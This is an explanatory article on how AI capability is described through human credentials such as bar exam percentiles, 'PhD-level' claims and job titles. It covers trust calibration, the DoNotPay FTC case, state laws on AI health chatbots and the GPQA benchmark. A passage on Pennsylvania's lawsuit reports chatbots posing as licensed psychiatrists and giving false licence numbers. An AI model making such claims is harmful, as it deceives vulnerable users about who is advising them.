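# Human Credential Comparisons in AI Communication and Their Effect on Trust

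## What human credential comparisons are and what well-placed trust means

A human credential comparison is a statement that describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by naming a human degree, licence, exam result, job rank or job title. AI companies use these comparisons in product launches, journalists repeat them, and officials use them to explain the technology to one another. Most concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. The comparisons are appealing because nearly everyone has some idea of what a lawyer or a doctoral graduate can do, while few people can interpret a technical benchmark score.

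Three well-known examples come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In March 2023 it announced that its model GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing exam for new lawyers in most US states. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* describes how prominently the company displayed the figure and how widely news outlets and legal scholars repeated it. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the newer GPT-5 as "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", as quoted in the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern".

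These sound like points on a single ladder, but they are different sorts of claim, resting on different sorts of evidence.

### Exams, percentiles, degrees, ranks and licences

An exam result is the narrowest of these claims and the easiest to check. Someone gave the system an exam, graded its answers and compared the score with those of human candidates. The score covers only what the exam tested, and a bar exam leaves out much of what lawyers do all day. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* points out that there are reasons to doubt the exam as a proxy for lawyerly competence in people as well as in AI systems. Readers easily overlook this gap. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release the Illinois Institute of Technology issued the day after GPT-4's launch, took the pass as proof that an AI program "can perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans".

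A percentile is the share of some group of people who scored lower. Testers call that group the norm group, and a different norm group gives a different number. Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests, gives each contestant a rating. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported that its model o1 reached a rating of 1673 in simulated contests, and put this at the 89th percentile. *CodeElo* (2025) contains a table of percentiles based on the public ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024, which puts 1673 between the 92nd and the 93rd. The two papers differ much more on the older model GPT-4o, whose rating of 808 is at the 11th percentile according to OpenAI but just above the 31st in the *CodeElo* table. Presumably the two papers counted different sets of users. Both norm groups, though, are made up of people who enter programming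 contests, so a rank within either one can't easily be converted into a rank among working programmers, let alone the general public.

In 2023, Google DeepMind created Levels of AGI, a scale that rates AI systems by human percentiles. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what human minds can do.) *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The scale separates depth from breadth by listing narrow and general systems in different columns. In the narrow column, the chess computer Deep Blue counts as a virtuoso, and spelling and grammar checkers such as Grammarly count as expert, though few people who heard that a program had reached expert level would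 think of a spelling checker.

Comparisons to academic degrees are vaguer. Altman said GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, which describes his impression of a conversation rather than a score. The BBC also noted that Elon Musk had called his own chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything" a month earlier. Universities award a doctorate for years of work that end in an original contribution to one narrow field. These comparisons claim less than a doctorate in that they don't require original research, but much more in that they cover every subject.

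How much readers can learn from a job rank depends largely on whether the speaker defines the job. OpenAI defined its "research intern" as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition covers the kind of task, the supervision and the length of the work, but not how often the system succeeds, which a manager would probably want to know first. The word "intern" can also lower expectations, because few employers would give an intern a task that takes a skilled researcher several days. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* mentioned "menial tasks", although the summary beneath it quoted the phrase about well-defined research tasks. Someone who read only the headline would expect less of the system than OpenAI had claimed. Underestimating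 a system also does harm, because people leave useful work undone.

A licence to practise a profession is partly a matter of law. The state permits a doctor to treat patients, a board can withdraw that permission, and a patient who is harmed can sue. A test score doesn't give an AI system this legal permission or accountability. According to the news site DIGIT, OpenAI itself stressed at the GPT-5 launch that ChatGPT is not a replacement for medical professionals, and described it as a partner that helps people interpret information and prepare for consultations. At the same launch, the public also heard that the system resembled an expert in any topic. Listeners can reconcile the two statements only if they distinguish what an expert knows from what a licensed professional may do and must answer for.

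### Why a credential tells an employer so much about a person

A person's credential is evidence of much more than the ability its test measured. Law schools turn away weaker applicants, and some of the students they admit drop out, so those who graduate are a selected group. Graduates have also spent years on varied work, most of it ungraded, that required them to follow instructions, fix mistakes and ask for help. Human abilities also tend to be correlated, so a person who does well on one demanding test will usually do better than average on others.

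An employer can assume that a newly qualified lawyer will notice when a contract is missing a page, and will remember on Thursday what a client told her on Tuesday. The bar exam tests neither ability, but the assumption is safe because hardly anyone gets through law school without them. Institutions also give people a reason to trust professionals. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to trust machines, gives the example of engineers. People trust them because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the individual.

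An AI system reaches the same exam score without having gone through an admissions office or spent three years among other students. Its abilities may go together as human abilities do, perhaps only for some groups of tasks, and finding out takes measurements across many tasks. Where the human pattern fails, the system shows uneven performance, meaning that it often succeeds at some tasks and often fails at others that a person of the stated rank would find equally easy. People who assume the human pattern, a habit that researchers call human projection, can then hand over easy-looking work that the system does badly and keep back hard-looking work that it would have done well.

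*A Definition of AGI* (2025) separates two parts of a human comparison. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a "well-educated adult" in both versatility (the breadth of its skills) and proficiency (their depth). A typical credential comparison gives evidence of proficiency at something, and the listener assumes the versatility. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its percentile scale, raises the related problem that a lack of empirical grounding makes progress hard to communicate. Its proposal begins with a list of the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match, which is much more informative than a single overall rank.

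There are also reasons to expect inflated claims to spread. In *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that commercial stakes make it tempting to announce human-like achievements. People are then prone to believe the announcements, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what they already think. This explains why a label might catch on without good evidence. Determining whether a given label is wrong requires trying the system on tasks where nobody had measured its performance when the comparison was made, and checking whether the label predicted the result.

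### Trust and reliance

Whether a label does harm or good depends on what people come to believe and what they then do. In everyday speech, people use "trust" for both. Researchers who study automation use separate terms, which predate chatbots and come from work on autopilots, ships and factories.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, whereas reliance is behaviour. Their review links the two through a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. When a person asks an AI system questions, trust amounts to the belief that the system will do a given task well, and reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects the output.

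Showing that a label raises trust does not show that it changes behavior. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. A generally trusting disposition also need not produce careless monitoring. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%.

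The standard terms for bad reliance date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by repeated false alarms. In AI research, over-reliance means accepting wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. As an example of over-reliance, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe under-reliance in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

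One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it oneself, even when the advice is wrong. Researchers have measured it in physicians, among others. People can also over-rely on a system when they check an answer carefully but lack the knowledge to find the error. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, write that people can come to trust a system without checking it if they lack confidence in themselves or already believe the system is more intelligent than they are. A title like "PhD-level" could plausibly create that belief in anyone without a doctorate, though this is an untested guess.

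Well-placed trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right on the task at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They also say that trust should have resolution, which means it rises and falls with capability. If several companies call their models PhD-level, a listener can't tell from the label which model is stronger. Their third requirement is specificity, which means that trust attaches to particular functions and to the system's current performance. A credential label works against specificity because it gives the entire system a single title.

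### Measuring the fit

Three simple quantities make these ideas precise:

- calibration gap = mean belief about accuracy − actual accuracy
- over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects the other 4, so her under-reliance is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. She also accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If she had predicted that the system would be right 90% of the time, her calibration gap would be +10 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that she had underrated the system.

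A gap of zero does not guarantee sensible reliance. A second user might correctly believe that the system is right 80% of the time but be unable to tell good answers from bad, and so accept 80 of the 100 at random. On average, he would accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. His over-reliance would be 80% and his under-reliance 20%, both worse than the first user's. A general description of a system, even an accurate one, can correct only a user's average level of trust and does not help him pick out which answers to doubt.

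Pooling tasks can also hide errors. Suppose the 100 questions are split evenly between two types, and the system gets 49 of 50 right (98%) on the first type and 31 of 50 (62%) on the second. Someone who expects 80% on both has a calibration gap of zero overall, but underrates the system by 18 points on the first type and overrates it by 18 on the second. When performance is uneven, a single number for the whole system can be right on average but wrong for every type of task, and so can a job title.

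People's beliefs about a system's accuracy can also change when its accuracy stays the same. Honeycutt and colleagues ran three experiments in which the system was always right 80% of the time, and asked participants to estimate its accuracy after each of three rounds. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a program that marked human faces in photographs, and their estimates fell between the first round and the last. In the other two, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and their estimates rose. Because beliefs can rise or fall depending on the task, researchers who want to attribute a change in trust to a label need a comparison group that does the same task without the label.

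A subtler problem with questionnaires is that their wording can closely resemble a credential comparison. One of the three statements these researchers used to measure trust, adapted from an established scale, is that the outputs are as good as "a highly competent person could produce". If an experimenter tells people that a system is expert-level and then asks them to rate this statement, they may agree partly because they have just been told so. It is harder to explain accepting a wrong answer this way, so studies that measure what people did deserve more weight.

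### Anthropomorphic wording

Critics of credential comparisons often also object to anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as attributing human-like properties, such as mental states, emotions or intentions, to things that are not human. The paper distinguishes this act by an observer from anthropomorphic design, which gives a system a name, a voice or a habit of saying "I". Anthropomorphic wording encourages observers to anthropomorphize an AI system by describing it as having human traits or performing mental acts. Even ordinary verbs can do this. In the paper's example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the program as a speaker who means something.

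A credential comparison can mislead without attributing a mind to the model. Someone who reads that "the model's contest rating is at the 89th percentile of Codeforces users" may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the model could take over the maintenance of a bank's software. Conversely, writing that a chatbot "thinks" about a question may give a false picture of how the program works without implying any particular level of skill. Freire and colleagues similarly note that a person can credit a system with competence without supposing that it feels anything.

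Credential comparisons often appear alongside language that makes a system sound like a person. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) advertised "built-in thinking that puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", which combines a mental act with a human rank. Job titles make the two even harder to separate, since an intern is by definition a person. Freire and colleagues observe that once people picture a language model as an assistant or a companion, they readily apply a whole set of social expectations to it, and "intern" presumably has a similar effect. An experiment on credential labels therefore has to keep the rest of the wording fixed. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether participants responded to the rank or to the suggestion that the system is a person.

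## Lawyer-level claims: the bar exam percentile and the "robot lawyer"

The bar exam was among the first professional licensing exams used to evaluate chatbots. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on the exam's multiple-choice questions, but not high enough to pass. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the full Uniform Bar Examination, at about the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th.

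### Where the 90th percentile came from

The exam has two halves, each worth 200 points. One is a six-hour test of 200 multiple-choice questions. The other is six hours of writing, with six essays and two exercises that candidates complete using only the materials provided. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing. States set their own pass marks, most often at 270, and GPT-4's total was above all of them.

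Anyone can check a passing score against the pass mark, but checking a percentile requires data on other test-takers' scores, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace the source of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had explained how it calculated percentiles for several other tests and attributed the rest to "official score distributions", but none of the sources it cited had any data on the bar exam. The closest Martínez found to an explanation was a footnote in a draft paper by Daniel Martin Katz and three colleagues, who ran the simulated exam. They wrote there that a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration" would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile.

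News outlets repeated the number without the footnote. The ABA Journal's headline, "Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile", stayed fairly close to what Katz and his colleagues had written. Forbes ran "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", which calls people lawyers before they have qualified and could easily lead a hurried reader to conclude that GPT-4 had outscored 90% of practising lawyers. A year later, Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, still ranked the announcement among the most celebrated moments of the AI revolution.

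### One score, several percentiles

Most unofficial estimates of bar exam percentiles rely on charts that Illinois published until 2019 for its own, similar exam. Martínez found that a score of 300, two points above GPT-4's, is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart. However, most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters in Illinois passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. On the July chart, which covers a stronger group, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

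Even the July group includes repeaters, about 23% of candidates nationally. To leave them out, Martínez estimated how first-time takers' scores are distributed. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and the examiners scale the written half to match, so he assumed an average total of 287.6. He then inferred the spread of scores from the pass mark and pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, and the rest is short arithmetic:

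- GPT-4's distance above the average = (298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations, which puts about 62% of first-time takers below it
- share of first-time takers below the usual pass mark of 270 ≈ 31%
- GPT-4's percentile among those who passed = (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Among people who qualified as lawyers, then, GPT-4 came slightly below the middle. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure in its results for a score of 300.) Martínez's estimates for the whole exam and for each half are as follows:

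| Norm group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Writing (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The right comparison group depends on what the percentile is supposed to show. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argues for comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare it with actual lawyers. Someone who barely passes with 270 ranks at the bottom of those who passed, but above 58% of the February candidates. Martínez also concedes that candidates have little professional reason to aim higher than a pass, so a high rank on the bar exam means less than a high rank on a test that decides who gets into the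 best law schools.

The correction can also mislead, because a reader who sees only that GPT-4 "didn't ace the bar exam after all" might think it failed. It passed regardless of which group of test-takers it is compared with.

The score also depended on how the testers wrote the prompt. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% right on average, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and his colleagues had reported. With a bare instruction to answer the question, it got 70.9% right, and with several worked examples in the prompt, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. On the exam's scale, the published multiple-choice score was therefore about six points below what a skilled user could get from GPT-4 and about eight points above what someone would get by simply pasting in a question.

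### The doubtful half of the exam

Martínez considers the written half closer to lawyers' daily work than the multiple-choice half, but it is also where GPT-4's score is least certain. Official graders train for the job and follow detailed guidelines for each question. They practise on 30 sample essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. Katz's team included trained lawyers but reported neither a rubric nor any training in bar exam grading. The team compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" that Maryland had published, and it is unclear what marks those answers had received.

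To check its grading, the team gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded the team's own. The team argued that any remaining error was unlikely to turn the pass into a fail. Martínez accepts this, since GPT-4 would still pass unless its written score was more than 28 points too high. The percentile is much more sensitive to grading error. If the graders were too generous by nine points, GPT-4's writing would rank below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers.

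OpenAI's own results on other exams are another reason for caution, because the bar exam percentile predicted them poorly. GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentile on a high school exam in English literature, and around the 54th on the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. It ranked no higher than GPT-3.5 on either, though it had supposedly climbed 80 percentile points on the bar exam. The bar exam percentile was also a poor predictor of law school exam results. Martínez cites work by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 scored below average on those exams, with grades from a B in tax to a C− in criminal law.

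### Whether a lawyers' exam suits a machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that exams designed for people reveal very little about how a language model will handle the problems professionals face. Their objection would apply even if OpenAI had chosen the best norm group and hired official graders.

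Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. Another researcher, Horace He, had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorized at least some solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the bar exam was probably an exception, because OpenAI's collaborators seemed to have run a fresh test. The ABA Journal reported that GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, ten months after its training data ended. But the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the examiners release for sale, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that outsiders can't verify the claim that GPT-4 hadn't seen them.

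Their deeper objection would stand even if every question were new. A model trained on a vast amount of text has seen many questions similar to those on the exam, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. It has much less to draw on when a client asks about a new technology or last week's court ruling. The bar exam also overemphasizes subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and underemphasizes practical skill. Martínez makes a similar point, writing that GPT-4 effectively takes a closed-book exam with the book open. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see researchers test models on tasks that professionals actually do, and study professionals who use AI tools at work.

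The best defense of the scores is that they tracked a real improvement between models. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 85 points out of 400, and comparing two models on the same exam doesn't require a human norm group. Martínez's corrections reduce the gain but don't eliminate it. They put GPT-3.5 at the 1st percentile of July candidates and GPT-4 at the 68th, an improvement he calls impressive. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, also describes the result as "unquestionably impressive", partly because candidates have to draft memos about complicated situations. It adds that a single pass offers limited insight into how the model would handle real legal problems.

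Some informal evidence also suggested that the gains weren't only a matter of recall. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a business school question on which small changes in wording that wouldn't fool a person led the older ChatGPT to answer incorrectly. A reader who tried the question on GPT-4 reported in the comments that it answered correctly every time. This was a brief trial of one question, but the result is consistent with the bar exam scores.

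I think both sides are partly right, in a way that matters for the label.

An exam can show that a new model is better than the last one without showing which parts of a lawyer's job it can do.

None of these figures describes the models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4. GPT-4's 90th percentile score and its weak essays are both poor guides to how well current models do legal work. Researchers still often use bar questions because they are easy to score, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* used them in 2025 to train and test models. But a test isn't trustworthy just because it is easy to score. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a review by Kapoor and colleagues, who concluded that the abilities with the most impact in law are the hardest to measure. A law firm choosing a current model would learn more from trying it on the firm's own contracts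 and filings than from any exam rank.

### The "robot lawyer" that nobody had tested

OpenAI at least based its claim on an exam. DoNotPay, which sold online subscriptions for help with consumer and legal problems, called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company charged $36 every two months and offered help with demand letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders and small claims lawsuits. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay's website credited the Los Angeles Times with calling the service "astonishingly similar" to human lawyers, when the words came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young people.

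According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of these features produced, and it had not hired lawyers to do so. The service relied partly on ChatGPT, and none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of US laws and court decisions.

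According to the complaint, when an assault victim used the "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident. It then invited questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings whatever the person typed. The feature produced a half-page letter that contained the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. A human lawyer would have asked what happened, when and where, because the answers determine whether there is a case. The failure had little to do with how much law the underlying model knew, because even a model with an excellent bar exam score can't apply the law to facts that the product never collects.

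DoNotPay had also received warnings. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, that the company would stop using the phrase "robot lawyer". The FTC alleges that the company kept using it, and used it again after a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported. The FTC (2025) approved the final order in January 2025 by a 5–0 vote. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

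*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the FTC's letters to members of the public who commented on the case, explains that the order requires that evidence to be "competent and reliable" and to meet the standards generally accepted in the relevant field. The rule covers claims about any professional service, so it would also apply if DoNotPay advertised a robot accountant. Two advocacy groups asked for further requirements, including mandatory disclaimers and audits of the AI system, but the FTC declined to add them. The order therefore governs what DoNotPay says about its product and does not stop it from selling a weak product that it describes honestly.

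Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case as ordinary enforcement against deception but refused to endorse the State Bar's separate claim that DoNotPay was practising law without a licence. He doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one.

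### Laws on professional titles

The DoNotPay order binds only that company. Several states have since passed general rules on how AI systems may present themselves, and nearly all of these rules concern health care.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The state already prohibited unlicensed people from using titles or letters that imply a licence to practise a health profession. The new law lets the licensing boards enforce those rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or in how it functions, which includes a chatbot that introduces itself as a licensed psychologist. The law also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice, and each use counts as a separate violation.

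The law does not stop AI systems from giving health advice, and it does not cover lawyers, so it would not apply to a "robot lawyer". Its effect on credential comparisons is less clear. Saying that a model passed a medical exam reports a result and probably doesn't imply a licence, while a phrase such as "your AI doctor" comes much closer to implying one. In *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the California Board of Psychology interprets the law broadly, saying that even clinical terminology can break it if consumers are led to believe that the system is acting as a licensed professional.

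Tennessee's SB 1580 deals with comparisons more directly by barring developers and deployers from advertising that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). The phrase "able to act as" covers claims about ability even when nobody pretends that the system is human or licensed. The law took effect in July 2026 and allows private lawsuits. Its central prohibition applies to what companies tell the public, so a chatbot may still discuss a user's low mood. Idaho passed a similar law the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Nebraska's version bars a conversational AI service from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, but lets it talk with users about mental health if it discloses that it is an AI.

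Other states restrict the service as well as the description:

- **Illinois** forbids companies to provide or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Quartz (2026) notes that the law leaves alone pastoral counselling, peer support and apps sold purely as self-help.
- **Nevada** bars companies from offering chatbots built to deliver mental health care, and from claiming that a chatbot can provide it. Therapists there and in Illinois may still use AI for administrative work such as transcription.
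- **Maine** reserves therapy, and the advertising of it, for licensed professionals.
- **Colorado** prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how licensed therapists may use AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).
- **Vermont** took up a similar combination in the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), which its sponsors introduced to regulate professionals' use of AI and to prohibit the sale of AI mental health services.

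Utah is more permissive and allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures. In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counted the five states in the list plus Rhode Island and Tennessee. Tennessee's inclusion is questionable because its law mainly bans making a claim.

Enforcement may be difficult. Illinois acts on complaints, and the Daily Herald reported doubts about whether a company could comply just by adding a disclaimer to its website.

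Pennsylvania has sued under a much older kind of law, its ban on practising medicine without a licence. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state asks for an injunction against Character Technologies, whose website lets users create and talk to fictional characters. A state investigator told a character called Emilie, listed as a "doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and empty. The chatbot offered to assess him, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. By then users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) writes that chatbots on five other services gave reporters false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

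Users set up many of these characters as role-play, and some surely know that Emilie is fictional. But a licence number, unlike "expert-level", is presented as a fact that a patient could look up, and it implies that a medical board backs the advice.

Private plaintiffs have gone further and challenged the advice itself. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which the plaintiff accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Careful wording won't be enough to protect a company if courts accept that theory.

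A bill in New York, S7263, would extend liability across many licensed professions, including law. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), people could sue for actual damages, and companies could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to an AI. The bill's official summary refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but critics believe the bill covers far more. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) warns that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. A chatbot that correctly explains a tenant's rights, without claiming to be a lawyer, might be a legal risk, and a cautious company could withhold useful answers as a result. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as pending there.

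## The "PhD-level" label, 2024 to 2026

A claim of "PhD-level" ability is harder to check than a comparison to the bar exam, whose contents anyone can look up. Doctorates have no standard exam or pass mark, and people who use the label rarely explain which doctoral graduates they have in mind. The label spread through a handful of public statements between June 2024 and August 2025. When OpenAI first attached a measurement to it, the company used a set of multiple-choice science questions.

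### From "specific tasks" to "any topic"

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the PhD comparison in June 2024 at Dartmouth College's engineering school. Digital Trends quotes her as saying that GPT-3 had "maybe toddler-level intelligence", that GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, and that the next couple of years would bring "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks". When the interviewer asked for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

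The words "for specific tasks" greatly limit the claim, but some retellings left them out. Golec (2024) kept them in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, the school's own write-up. A post on X that Digital Trends embedded just below the quotation omitted them and claimed that the next generation "will be PhD-level". A year later, Fortune (2025) wrote that Murati had predicted "PhD-level intelligence", also without mentioning tasks.

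The first measurement came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opens by saying that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a benchmark of physics, biology and chemistry problems. It later adds that the results do not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only more proficient at some problems that someone with a PhD should be able to solve. The same page reports that human evaluators did not prefer the early version, o1-preview, to the older GPT-4o on some natural language tasks. ChatGPT users got o1-preview on the day of the announcement. It scored 73.3% on the benchmark's hardest questions, compared with 77.3% for o1.

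Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Musk said that "with respect to academic questions" it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). He added that it sometimes lacked common sense and had not yet discovered new physics, but said such a discovery was just a matter of time. TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update* gave the claim as "better than PhD level at everything". Engadget kept the remark about common sense but left out the one about academic questions.

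xAI also had a test score to show. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Engadget reported that Grok 4 solved around 40% of them, and a version that runs several agents together solved over 50%. Failing half an exam sounds like a weak basis for Musk's claim. On the other hand, no doctoral graduate has studied all those subjects, and most would probably fail far more than half.

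A month later, Sam Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert "in any topic", which Fortune (2025) also reported. In fourteen months, OpenAI's spokespeople had widened the claim from "specific tasks" to "some problems" to "any topic". The BBC's headline left out the one remaining qualifier, that GPT-5 "really feels like" such an expert.

Altman also ranked the older models higher than Murati had. She had compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a high school student. He compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, though GPT-3 hadn't improved in the meantime. Both executives were giving impressions, and a listener who measured progress in school years would have got a different answer from each. The ranks also don't reliably rise with ability, since by September 2026 OpenAI was calling a much stronger system an "intern".

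### GPQA, the test behind the label

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions from specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, experts with doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes found later. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with more than half an hour and unrestricted use of the web.

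Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected score *s* is:

- s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4
- so k = (s − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

By this formula, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The figures are rough because people rule out some options before they guess, but they show that general ability and a search engine helped the outsiders little.

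OpenAI tested o1 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected for difficulty and quality. The human score for comparison depends on who took the test. Experts with PhDs recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70%, according to a news extract on the website Human Progress. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65% for experts on Diamond, which looks like the figure for the full set of 448 questions. LabIndex, an unsigned reference site, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, which would put o1 below the experts.

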